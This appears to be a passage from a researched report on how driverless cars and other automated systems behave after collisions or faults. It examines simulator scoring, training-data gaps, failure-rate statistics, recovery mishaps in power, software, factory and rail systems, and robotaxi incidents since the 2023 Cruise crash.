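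The simulator must also handle contact between objects, and the available tools differ. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the scoring for software that drives long simulated routes. nuPlan, a benchmark from the driverless car company Motional, and the Waymo simulator described in *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) both use short scenes from recorded traffic. GPUDrive, used in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), and the simulator in *SceneFactory* (2026), which models physical forces, are mainly for training. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) describes the training of an end-to-end driving system.

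| Tool or study | What happens at a collision | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard | The score drops | The route continues |
| nuPlan | The score drops if the car was at fault | The scene continues, for up to 15 seconds in all, but the struck object no longer counts |
| Waymax, from Fu and colleagues | The simulator records that two outlines overlap | The scene runs for its fixed number of steps |
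| GPUDrive, in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* | The simulator ignores it | The scene runs to its end, at 9 seconds |
| *SceneFactory* | The car receives a penalty and its run ends | The simulator moves the car to a spot 1,000 meters away |
| *From Imitation to Exploration* | The car receives a penalty and the episode ends | Nothing |

The practice of ending training episodes at a collision dates back to at least 2017. In the original CARLA paper's training task, an episode ended when the car collided or reached its goal, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). *From Imitation to Exploration* explains that ending an episode early speeds up trial-and-error learning, since continuing after a failure adds little information about how to avoid it.

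Four of the six simulators keep running after a collision, but continuing the simulation does not by itself test how the driving system responds to the crash.

nuPlan's scoring allows no at-fault collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and the rest of the score is multiplied by the collision result, so a car that causes such a collision has already failed the scene. nuPlan then drops the struck pedestrian from its measurements, so dragging the person does not make the result worse. Pedestrians also follow their recorded paths, even in the version where other vehicles react to the car, so a pedestrian keeps walking after being run over. None of the 14 scenario types in nuPlan's challenge begins after a collision.

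Waymax registers a collision when two rectangles overlap in a view from above, so this check cannot distinguish a person under the car from a person brushing its door. Fu and colleagues built the tool to study driving behavior and chose not to simulate sensors, so it cannot reproduce the lidar's poor view of someone near the bumper. The GPUDrive study includes only vehicles, and its simulated drivers observe only the current moment. A driver without memory cannot infer that a pedestrian who was visible a second ago may now be under the car.

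SceneFactory models the physics of a collision more closely. It registers a collision when the force reaches 25 newtons, a small fraction of the force of a car hitting a person at city speed. The simulator then removes the car, so it can't test how the car responds after the collision.

Newer safety assessments follow a similar pattern. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a catalog of driving skills. It divides most of them into the time before and after another road user gets in the way. The second period may not follow a crash, since the other road user may never touch the car, and the assessment counts a collision once for the whole case. Autoware collided in about 32 percent of 37 right turns. Alongside habits it calls overreactions, the assessment also lists that Autoware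 often waited several seconds before driving on after someone had used a crosswalk. The Cruise car should have waited on October 2, though waiting may be a nuisance in ordinary traffic.

Engineers search crash records for new scenarios, but those records can have the same gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crashes of automated and human-driven cars, and it classifies each crash by its first harmful event. That rule would classify the October 2 crash as a vehicle striking a pedestrian, so an engineer who looked only at crash types would not learn about the dragging.

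### Scores that reward driving on

The CARLA leaderboard does let a car keep going after it hits someone, which makes its incentives worth checking. A car's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes multiplied by a penalty factor:

*P* = 1 / (1 + sum of the infraction coefficients)

Hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0, the highest on the list. Hitting another vehicle has 0.7, and running a red light 0.4.

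Suppose a car hits a pedestrian 30 percent of the way along its route and commits no other infraction. If it stays where it is, the leaderboard ends the run as blocked after 180 simulated seconds, and the car scores 30 × 1/2, or 15. If it drives on and finishes the route, it scores 100 × 1/2, or 50. Even if it hits a second pedestrian on the way, it scores 100 × 1/3, or about 33. Staying put scores higher than finishing with a second pedestrian collision only if the first collision happens more than two-thirds of the way along the route.

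The leaderboard allows a short pause. A car that waited two minutes and then drove on would risk a penalty for slow driving, with a coefficient of at most 0.4 for that quarter of the route. This would lower the score from 50 to no less than about 42. But waiting for rescuers to free someone takes longer than three minutes, and a car that waits that long is scored as stuck.

A related problem is that *From Imitation to Exploration* can penalize a collision less than taking too long to make progress. The penalty is 1 + *v* points for a collision at speed *v*, in meters per second, and 10 points for taking too long. At the Cruise car's impact speed of 18.6 mph, or 8.3 meters per second, the collision penalty would be 9.3 points.

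These are research tools. Nobody uses a CARLA score to approve a robotaxi, and a company can write its own scoring rules. But researchers choose designs partly by their scores, and a design earns no points on this leaderboard for keeping the car beside an injured person.

### Why imitation data has so few crashes

Imitation learning trains a model to drive by copying recorded driving, which contains very few crashes. The public dataset that Waymax uses has more than 100,000 nine-second snippets, or about 250 hours. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human crash rate in San Francisco of one per 24,800 kilometers. At an average of 24 kilometers per hour, the recording cars would cover 6,000 kilometers in 250 hours. At the human crash rate, their expected total is about 0.24 crashes.

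A company with a large fleet has far more data. At the same rate, 100 million kilometers would include about 4,000 crashes, but most would be minor, and few would leave someone on the ground next to the car. Even in the best examples, the driver stops and gets out after hitting someone, so the recording shows a parked car. A model could learn from this to stay still, but not how to find out whether anyone is underneath.

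*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what happens without such examples. Its planner was trained in CARLA on about 500,000 samples from a rule-based expert driver, all showing successful driving. The planner was excellent by the usual measures, scoring 74.7 on one benchmark, slightly above the expert's 73. After collisions, however, it often kept accelerating and caused further impacts. It had no examples of what to do, so it went back to regular driving.

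Two choices in preparing the data, both sensible for a benchmark, made the gap wider. The researchers removed samples in which another vehicle had run into the stationary car, so even these few collisions never reached the model. They also gave the model information about pedestrians only while the pedestrians were moving, to avoid a standoff in which the car and a simulated pedestrian each waited for the other. As a result, the planner would have no information about a person lying motionless in the road.

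PlanT 2.0 and the Cruise car both drove on after a collision, Cruise's because its software followed a rule for the wrong kind of collision and PlanT 2.0 because it had no rule for any. PlanT 2.0 ran only in simulation, with exact positions for the objects it was given, and Gerstenecker and colleagues warn that some of its failures may be specific to CARLA. Their explanation should still apply more widely, because any model trained only on successful driving lacks examples of what to do after a crash. They also point out that driving on can raise a CARLA score, because the car may get clear of the scene and complete its route.

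### What newer methods change

If recordings lack crashes, a computer can generate them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes with realistic human reactions, such as emergency braking just before impact. CrashSim improves on generators whose simulated drivers barely react. But the paper's evidence of realism concerns the lead-up to the collision, including acceleration in the last four seconds.

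*CrashAgent* (2025) goes further, with scenario building blocks that include "crash and move", "crash and lane change", "crash and speed change" and one for avoiding a secondary crash. An engineer could use these to test how a robotaxi responds when the vehicle beside it hits something and keeps moving. Reproducing October 2 would also require a simulated pedestrian who can fall and simulated sensors that can lose track of that pedestrian.

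In self-play, many copies of a driving model share a simulated road and learn by trial and error, so crashes happen without anyone designing them. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reached their goals 99.81 percent of the time in unseen scenes but crashed about once every half hour of driving. If the simulation continues after contact, these crashes provide many post-crash situations. But the scenes last only nine seconds and contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

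The same study tested these agents on an unfamiliar task. When the researchers placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the success rate fell from 100 percent to 53.5 percent. Training the agents on those scenes brought it back to 100 percent within 15 minutes. This is encouraging, since a few well-made examples might also teach a model to stay still after a crash. But the researchers first had to identify the missing situation, and success on 13 practiced scenes is weak evidence of how the agents would handle the next unfamiliar situation.

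Some self-play methods discard the situations needed to learn a post-collision response. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) ends a car's run as "unrecoverable" when its goal is behind it. This keeps training stable and saves time, but it would also remove a car that a crash had spun around. The method penalizes only the car at fault in a collision, so the penalty doesn't train the other car to limit the damage.

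World models similarly depend on their data. A world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, so that a driving system can practice in the scenes it predicts. If every training episode ends at contact, as in *From Imitation to Exploration*, the model has no data showing what a collision does to the people involved.

An end-to-end system, in which a single network turns sensor data into a driving plan, might need no separate category for side impacts and so might avoid Cruise's particular mistake. But reviewers would have no rule to read. Someone reviewing Cruise's design could have asked what the car would do if it misjudged the side of the impact. With a fully learned response, the only way to find out is to create that situation and run the network. A company can avoid this problem by adding a written collision rule that overrides the learned driver.

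The newer tools make post-crash tests easier to build, but someone still has to decide to start a test at the moment of impact and to score what the car does next.

### How rare is once in 10 to 100 million miles?

Instead of designing tests, a developer can drive the vehicles and count the failures. Cruise estimated that its software's error would recur at a rate of one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its engineers spent three days deriving that rate from their three-week review.

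If such events happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the expected number in *m* miles is *rm*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rm*). Over 5 million miles, Cruise's estimate gives between 0.05 and 0.5 expected events.

| Miles driven | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.05 to 0.5 | 5 to 39 percent |
| 30 million | 0.3 to 3 | 26 to 95 percent |
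| 100 million | 1 to 10 | 63 to over 99.9 percent |
| 300 million | 3 to 30 | 95 to nearly 100 percent |

A company could therefore drive 5 million miles without such an event and learn very little, because that was the more likely outcome even at the high end of the estimate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the company needs to drive enough miles *m* without an event that the chance of seeing none at rate *r* would be only 5 percent. Solving e^(−*rm*) = 0.05 gives *rm* ≈ 3. The company would need about 30 million event-free miles to rule out a rate of one event per 10 million miles, and about 300 million to rule out one per 100 million.

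For 950 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, that would take from ten and a half months to more than eight and a half years. If one event occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 47 million or 474 million miles. Robotaxi companies also update their software often, and any significant change weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

The crash itself is evidence about the estimate. If Cruise's driverless cars had covered 5 million miles by then, the chance of an event of this kind was 39 percent at the high end of the range and 5 percent at the low end. That favors the high end, but by less than the roughly eightfold difference suggests. A large fleet has many possible rare failures, and Cruise calculated a rate for this one because it had just happened.

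The estimate matters more as fleets grow. A hypothetical fleet of 2,700 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover about 100 million miles a year and have one to ten such events in that time at Cruise's rate. This is only an illustration, because the rate is for software that Cruise recalled in 2023, and another company's could be much higher or lower.

Most of those miles don't show how the car behaves after a crash, because it hits nothing in them. Engineers can instead begin every simulated test at an impact. If the software responds correctly in all of 300 impacts drawn at random from a realistic range, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it would get fewer than 1 in 100 wrong across that range. With 3,000 impacts, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000. The difficulty is choosing a realistic range, since 3,000 impacts with a perfect view of the pedestrian would show nothing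 about the October 2 crash.

Cruise evidently could run tests of this kind, because it ran "extensive" simulations of similar circumstances within three weeks of the crash. It has not said publicly whether it had run any before the crash.

### What a coverage figure can claim

Scenario coverage is the share of situations a vehicle could meet on the road that its analysis and tests represent. A company might state it as a percentage of a list of scenarios, but that percentage doesn't account for situations missing from the list. Software can pass all 14 of nuPlan's scenario types without being tested on the aftermath of a crash, because none of them includes it.

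Testing a fuller list of scenarios is practical. Suppose an analyst chooses 10 positions for the person relative to the car, 3 postures, 8 points of impact, 5 speeds, 3 levels of light and 3 degrees of sensor obstruction. At 20 seconds each, the 10,800 combinations take 60 hours of simulated time, which a company could run overnight on a few dozen computers. But if the analyst leaves out sensor obstruction, the software could pass all 3,600 remaining combinations, and the report would show 100 percent coverage, with the October 2 flaw still in place.

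Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much a list omits. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. If a company sorts 1,000 collisions and 40 are one of a kind, the next collision has about a 4 percent chance of being unlike any before. If no two of the five known collisions between Cruise's cars and pedestrians were alike, the estimate for Cruise is 100 percent. A record that small gives no reason to think Cruise had seen most of the ways its cars could hit someone. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the collisions.

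Software fixes raise the same issue. Cruise said that with its update, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident." That test is necessary, but it covers only one scenario. The recall report includes no results for others, such as one in which a person has fallen beside the rear wheel.

A coverage figure can be evidence of how often the software responded acceptably to certain kinds of impact in a simulator with known limits. The figure cannot rule out other dangerous kinds of impact, so ISO 21448 also calls for a search for unknown hazardous scenarios.

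Many safety engineers would say that an open-ended hazard calls for a safe default more than a longer list of scenarios. Koopman's lessons from the crash support this view. He expects many messy situations that a design team considers unforeseeable, and warns developers against letting their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering. If a car stays still after any collision until there is good evidence that moving is safe, its designers do not have to foresee another car throwing a pedestrian into its lane.

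The reply is persuasive because a car that stays still by default needs only a short list of reasons to move, rather than an endless list of reasons to stay still. Testing must still show that the car doesn't wrongly conclude that the space around and beneath it is clear, and that it detects the collision in the first place. If the car touches a person too softly to detect the impact, the default never takes effect and doesn't protect them.

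## Where else have automatic recovery actions made an accident worse?

Power companies, factories, railways and software firms have long had to decide whether a system that stops after a fault may restart by itself. They all use automatic recovery, because most faults are minor and a quick restart avoids a long interruption. Occasionally, though, the recovery does more harm than the fault because it relies on wrong information about what has failed or who is nearby. The Cruise pullover relied on wrong information of this kind, although its share of the pedestrian's injuries is unknown.

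Investigators study automatic recovery actions that go wrong, and almost nobody reports on the ones that work. The documented cases therefore show how these actions can cause harm, but not how often they do.

### Power restored to a fallen line

An automatic circuit recloser is a switch that cuts the power when a line develops a fault, waits briefly, and turns the power back on. If the fault is still there, it cuts the power again. After a set number of attempts, commonly up to three, it leaves the power off until someone restores it by hand.

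The wait is useful because many faults clear themselves, as when a branch blows against a wire and drops off. In the Australian state of Victoria, about 70 to 75 percent of faults in a typical year are temporary, according to *Electricity-caused fire*, a chapter of the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's report on the fires of February 7, 2009. Without a recloser, each of these faults would cut off customers for one to three hours while a crew replaced a fuse and inspected the line.

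On February 7, a wire that was probably 43 years old broke on a rural line serving 20 customers. The recloser restored the power three times. The fallen wire threw out plasma at 5,000°C at the initial fault and at each attempt. The arcing lasted 3.6 seconds in total, compared with the 0.2 seconds it would have lasted without reclosing. The resulting Kilmore East fire killed 119 people. Expert evidence to the commission indicated that the fire probably would not have started if the power had stayed off after the first cut.

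The recloser worked as designed, but it responded to the current in the line and could not detect that the wire was lying on the ground. Its settings also suited an average day, when more than two-thirds of faults clear themselves. That day, only 85 of the 264 outages on the same company's larger lines, or 32 percent, came from temporary faults, and the weather could make any fire uncontrollable.

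Repeated attempts are riskier than a single one because a failed attempt is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose the first attempt clears nine in ten temporary faults. If 70 of every 100 faults are temporary, 37 faults remain afterward, and 30 of them (81 percent) are permanent. With the February 7 proportions, about 71 remain and 68 of them (96 percent) are permanent, so almost every further attempt would send power into a damaged line.

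The power companies had analyzed this hazard but misjudged where it applied. For at least 20 to 30 years, they had switched off reclosing on some lines on days of extreme fire risk, but not on most rural single-wire lines. Powercor left reclosing on for all of its single-wire lines because a table from the old state utility listed their fault energy as too low to matter. It could not find the analysis behind the table. SP AusNet, which ran the line that started the Kilmore East fire, switched reclosing off only where the fault current could exceed 3,500 amperes and the substation lacked a device to limit it. It had warned in one of its own documents that if reclosing contributed to a fire, "defence of the situation would be difficult".

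The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission recommended disabling reclosing on single-wire lines for the six riskiest weeks of every fire season, and allowing one reclosing attempt on larger lines on days when the state bans all outdoor fires. One attempt clears most temporary faults, and the larger lines supply hospitals and water pumps, which single-wire lines rarely do. The commission also wanted the state to make the decision, because the power companies had a financial incentive to keep the power on.

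The state government appointed a group to work out how to do this, according to the Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce's *Final Report* (2011). The Victorian Government has since reported that 30,000 km of single-wire lines are protected by reclosers, which are meant to cut the power when a fault occurs.

### A 43-second fault and a day of repairs

Software failures are useful for comparison because companies often publish detailed timelines. On October 21, 2018, maintenance work at GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code, cut the connection between its main East Coast data center and the rest of its network. The connection returned after 43 seconds, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), but the company's failover software had already begun switching to databases on the West Coast.

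The East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast, and the West Coast databases were now collecting changes that the East Coast lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back. Many of GitHub's programs also ran in the East and could not handle the delay of sending each request across the country. The engineers put protecting users' data ahead of restoring the service quickly, and the disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the original fault.

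Like the recloser, the failover software worked as configured. GitHub decided to reconfigure it so that it could no longer move the main databases to another region automatically.

A one-minute wait would have outlasted the fault. It would also have added a minute to the interruption whenever a data center really failed, but the 2018 disruption lasted 1,451 minutes.

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, had a more complicated failure in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, a software defect made one of its database services unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Engineers had restored the service's address records by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption continued for almost 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m.

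The recovery itself caused some of that delay. The system that manages AWS's servers tried to reconnect to a very large number of them. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and the system then queued more. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers got the system working again by limiting new requests and restarting parts of it.

Later that morning, automatic health checks began marking working equipment as failed because network settings had not yet reached newly started servers. Automatic failover then took usable capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors.

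The original defect triggered these events, so the evidence does not justify blaming recovery for most of the damage. AWS kept automatic failover but announced a limit on how much capacity failover can remove. It also planned new tests of the server recovery process that had stalled.

### Machines that restart with people inside

On June 18, 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, and three co-workers entered a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea, who died of her injuries. The US Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) does not identify what triggered the restart, so this may not have been a purely automatic recovery. The sensor fault may have been the only thing keeping the robot still,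 in which case clearing it let the robot resume work with people inside.

US rules already required employers to cut the energy supply to a machine before anyone serviced it, and clearing a sensor fault counts as servicing, as The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) reports. Workers also lock the supply off so that nobody can restore it while they are inside. Federal inspectors found that Ajin had let people enter without shutting the robot down and had not provided the locks. The company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2020, and a judge ordered it to pay $1.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

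Machinery standards are meant to make safety depend less on whether a manager enforces the rule. ISO 14118 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for building protection against unexpected start-up into machines, so that people can safely enter their danger zones. Its contents list, as published by the Finnish standards body SFS, has separate entries for start-up when power returns, unintended start commands and keeping a stop command in force.

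A related standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), on equipment that detects people near machines, has a section on restart interlocks. These keep a machine stopped after a safety device trips, even if the device no longer detects anyone, until a person deliberately resets it.

### Trains that leave with someone in the doors

Trains normally cannot depart until a control circuit confirms that the doors have closed and locked, but a door can lock with a person's hand or bag in it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) warns in *Summary of Learning 03* (2026) that door systems cannot always detect thin objects. In November 2024, a train at Ealing Broadway station in London dragged a passenger about 12 meters by the hand before another passenger and a staff member pulled the person free (RAIB, *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway*, 2026).

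The circuit can also give a false signal. The NTSB, which investigates US transportation accidents, found that a short circuit allowed a Boston subway train to leave in April 2022 with a passenger's upper body caught in the doors. The passenger ran alongside the train until he hit a wall at the end of the platform and died (NTSB, 2023).

These were ordinary departures, not recoveries from a fault, but they show how a safety check can pass while someone is in danger. The circuit detects the state of the doors, and the railway relies on that as evidence that nobody is caught.

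Shanghai's Line 15 has run without drivers since it opened in January 2021 (Railway Gazette, 2021). A year later, a closing door caught an elderly woman on a platform there, and she died. *Woman dies after incident at Shanghai metro* (Zhou, 2022) reported that the operator said it was investigating the cause. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, attributes the train's departure to a manual override of its safety controls and a late emergency stop. If that unconfirmed account is right, a person's decision allowed the train to leave.

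IEC 62267, the international standard for driverless urban trains, is organized around the tasks that must still be done when a train has no staff. The technical system must ensure that it is safe for the train to start, and IEC (2009) includes a section on keeping the train immobile while passengers get on and off. The standard treats a hazard analysis of each new system as necessary, but it does not require a safeguard against every hazard, since the operator and the regulator may judge some risks tolerable.

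IEC (2011) also published the general analysis behind the standard. The analysis lists hazards with their causes, triggers and possible safeguards, so a railway can start from a public list and add the hazards specific to its own line. Cruise had given other robotaxi companies no such list.

### When stopping is also dangerous

A rule that suits a factory robot may not suit a car, because the consequences of staying stopped and the time available to check vary greatly.

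| Stopped system | Cost of staying stopped | Who can check before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Lost production | The workers in the enclosure |
| Rural power line | Customers lose power, usually for hours | A crew that inspects the line |
| Database | Users cannot save or retrieve data | Engineers on call |
| Train at a platform | Delays along the line | Platform staff or a control center |
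| Burning train in a tunnel | Passengers exposed to smoke and heat | A control center, with very little time |
| Robotaxi in a traffic lane | Blocked traffic and perhaps a second crash | Remote staff, then people at the scene |

A ban on automatic restart is easy to justify for the robot, but a car stopped in a live lane is more like a train on fire in a tunnel. Stopping the train at once would leave passengers in the tunnel with the fire. After a 2003 arson attack on a South Korean subway, Shanghai's metro revised its plans so that a train that catches fire between stations continues to the nearest platform if it can, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Metro weathers many a storm by keeping track of safety* (2021).

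The Victorian rules are a better model for cars than a complete ban because they weigh the harm from a restart against the harm from an outage. However, they depend on conditions the operator can check in advance, such as the type of line and the day's fire warning. A robotaxi can rely less on advance checks because the danger depends on where one person is lying at that moment.

Factories and railways also control who comes near the machine. A factory robot has an enclosure, and IEC 62267 applies only to trains on their own separate track. Workers inside the enclosure can hold the locks that keep the robot off. A pedestrian under a car has no way to keep it from moving and may be unable to call out, so someone else has to discover that they are there.

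A fixed delay also helps less with a car than with a power line or a database. The recloser's delay gives a branch time to fall away, and a minute's delay would have been long enough for GitHub's connection to return. But a person trapped under a car usually can't get out alone, so if nobody looks underneath during the delay, moving the car afterward will be just as dangerous.

### Checking before a restart

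The more useful precedent is deliberate confirmation, which requires evidence about the danger itself before movement is permitted. The end of a fault signal or the passing of time is not enough, because a door can lock with someone caught in it, and a sensor fault can clear while someone is still inside a robot's enclosure. A car that has just hit someone would need evidence of where that person is before it moves.

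The evidence should also come from a source that does not share the original error. In the AWS outage, the health checks failed for the same reason that had disrupted the new servers, so they did not reliably show which equipment worked. Even a human remote assistant will probably repeat the software's mistake if they see only its reconstruction of the crash. Raw video or a witness on the street could correct it.

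Automatic recovery actions also need their own hazard analysis, as Cruise's pullover did, and their own tests. GitHub concluded that faster responses and tighter controls were not enough, and committed to testing failure scenarios before they could affect users. Its engineers can cause a network failure on purpose and watch what the failover software does. A robotaxi company can run a similar test on a track with a dummy under the car.

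Such an analysis has to include the cases that look least serious. Victoria's power companies concentrated on high-energy faults, but the deadliest fire began on a line whose fault energy they considered low. Cruise's rule for seemingly minor impacts had the same weakness.

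## What have other robotaxis done after collisions since 2023?

In May 2025, nineteen months after the Cruise crash, a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco began moving while a fallen scooter rider lay beside it. It did not touch the rider again. This is the closest any documented case has come to repeating Cruise's failure. Other robotaxis have stayed where they were, pulled over on a person's instructions, or driven on after hitting an object. Published accounts of several crashes don't cover what the car did next.

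| Case | First contact | What the robotaxi did next | Injuries | Finding or design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, San Francisco, May 8, 2025 | An electric scooter hit the car | Began moving with the rider on the ground beside it, then stopped | Minor, from the first contact | Recall for a software defect; new software |
| Waymo, Scottsdale, November 2025 | A tire stopped on the foot of a passenger getting out | Stayed still until rescuers lifted it | Moderate foot injury | None known |
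| Hello, Zhuzhou, December 6, 2025 | The car hit two pedestrians | Unknown; it was stationary when rescuers lifted it off one of them | Both pedestrians in intensive care | No known finding on the cause; service suspended |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 23, 2026 | The car hit a child | Stopped in its lane, then moved to the curb on a remote assistant's directions | Minor | Two federal investigations; no cause determined as of March 2026 |
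| Tesla, Austin, August 2026 | The car drove into plastic posts | Continued its trip | None reported | None known |

### Zoox: moving beside a fallen rider

Zoox said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its robotaxi was empty and stopped when a scooter hit it, and that it started to move after the rider fell directly next to it. Zoox had earlier said that the robotaxi was turning at low speed, continued its turn after the contact, and then stopped (Claims Journal, 2025). Both accounts could be true if the car had paused partway through the turn. Neither explains why it stopped again, so it is unclear whether the software detected the rider or something else stopped the car.

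According to the recall report, the software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots right beside the vehicle, and the vehicle might then drive away. This could happen when the vehicle was stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1.1 mph). The defect affected all 270 vehicles that used the software.

The Cruise crash had partly the same cause. In both cases, the software lost track of a person who was low on the ground and very close to the car, and nothing else kept the car stopped. But Zoox did not report that its software had misjudged the side of the impact or used a faulty map, and its robotaxi seems to have been resuming its trip instead of pulling over.

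Zoox argued that the problem does not arise at higher speeds because a moving vehicle is very unlikely to lose track of someone nearby, and because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But the scooter rider was lying there because of an impact, and the car moved anyway. Zoox did not explain why the separate system failed to prevent this. The contact may have been too soft to detect, or the system may have alerted remote staff without making the car wait for them, as Cruise's did. A better sensor would fix only the first problem.

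Zoox paused all its driverless operations after the crash and reported it to NHTSA the next day. By May 21, it had updated the software on every vehicle in use on public roads. According to Carrier Management (2025), the new software tracks nearby pedestrians better and keeps the vehicle from moving when someone is close. Preventing movement still depends on tracking, because the software has to detect the person. Zoox tested the change in simulation and on real vehicles, but the recall report contains no results. Zoox had also issued a recall earlier that month, after an April crash with a car in Las Vegas, but NHTSA's record describes a different problem that occurred only above 40 mph.

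The oldest version of Zoox's defective software dates from August 2024, ten months after the Cruise crash. By then, any robotaxi company could reasonably have foreseen that a person might be on the ground beside the car. Zoox had evidently planned for collisions, since it had built a system to detect them. But that system gave the least protection when the car was stationary or barely moving, which is when the software determines whether the car sets off again.

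### Waymo in Santa Monica: stopping before pulling over

Waymo's collision in Santa Monica shows that a robotaxi can pull over after hitting someone without causing further harm. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo was driving north past a line of stopped cars near an elementary school. A 9-year-old got out of one of them and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit the child with the area near its front right headlight.

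According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, but that comparison covers only the first impact.

The child fell, got up and walked to the east curb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb, a little north of the crash site. It stayed there until police arrived and, by Waymo's account, cleared it to leave. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published how long the car was stopped in the lane before it moved to the curb.

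The Cruise car also headed for the side of the road after hitting a pedestrian, but in Santa Monica the child had already walked away and a human assistant directed the car to move. The assistant still needed to know where the child was, because a northbound car normally pulls over to the east curb, where the child had gone. The published accounts do not describe what the assistant checked before moving the car.

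The crash was also a fairly easy case, because a child who stands up and walks to the sidewalk is much easier to see than someone lying against a bumper. It is therefore good evidence that Waymo's procedure can work, but it doesn't show much about how the procedure would handle a person the cameras can't see. NHTSA opened its own investigation, which covers an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles.

### When staying still also has a cost

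In Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo stopped with a tire on a passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces Waymo's account to NHTSA. Just after midnight, two passengers in the back of the moving car took off their seatbelts and opened a door. The car detected the open door and began to slow in its lane, but one passenger stepped out before it had stopped, and the right rear tire came to rest on the passenger's foot. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* identifies the passenger as a teenager.

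Rolling forward a few inches might have freed the foot, but it might also have crushed more of it or caught the passenger's leg. Staying still was probably safer for a car with no one on board who could look under the wheel, but it left the passenger pinned until crews arrived. Waymo did not say how long that took. A robotaxi that has to stay still after contact therefore also needs a fast way to get help.

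A stationary robotaxi can be hit again, too. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces a filing about a July 2026 crash in Las Vegas. An SUV hit a slowing Waymo from behind, struck a utility pole, then traveled backward and hit the Waymo again after it had stopped. The second impact probably came within seconds of the first, so pulling over would hardly have helped. A crash in which an unrelated vehicle arrives a minute later would better test whether a robotaxi should clear the lane.

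There is less evidence about the Baidu robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in Wuhan in July 2024. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* describes images of a person sitting on the street in front of the car. The car had evidently not driven over that spot, but photographs cannot show whether it moved after the contact.

### Driving on after hitting an object

A passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi driving into plastic posts marking a curb extension. According to TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again, drove through the posts with an audible thud and continued its trip. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes the same video somewhat differently, saying the car sat among the posts for several seconds and could not reverse out. Street images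 show the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

The crash resembles Cruise's only in that the car kept moving after contact. The posts were in front of the Tesla before it hit them, while the woman in San Francisco was almost hidden from the Cruise car's lidar. Nobody has published whether Tesla's software detected the collision. Driving on was a minor matter if the software detected it and correctly identified what the car had hit. If it detected nothing, a Tesla could also keep driving after a soft contact with a person.

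Crashes with a person in the driver's seat need separate treatment. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a car from the self-driving company Avride ran over a duck in Austin in the spring of 2026 and kept going. A witness saw a person in the driver's seat who did not stop to look. That person could have braked, so the crash does not show what the software would have done alone. Avride temporarily kept its cars off the roads around a nearby park.

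The same caution applies to driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, which require the driver to watch the road at all times. If such a car continues after hitting something, the driver has also failed to stop it. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies have reported automated driving systems as driver assistance, and the reverse, so official data have sometimes mixed the two groups.

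### Crashes with an unknown ending

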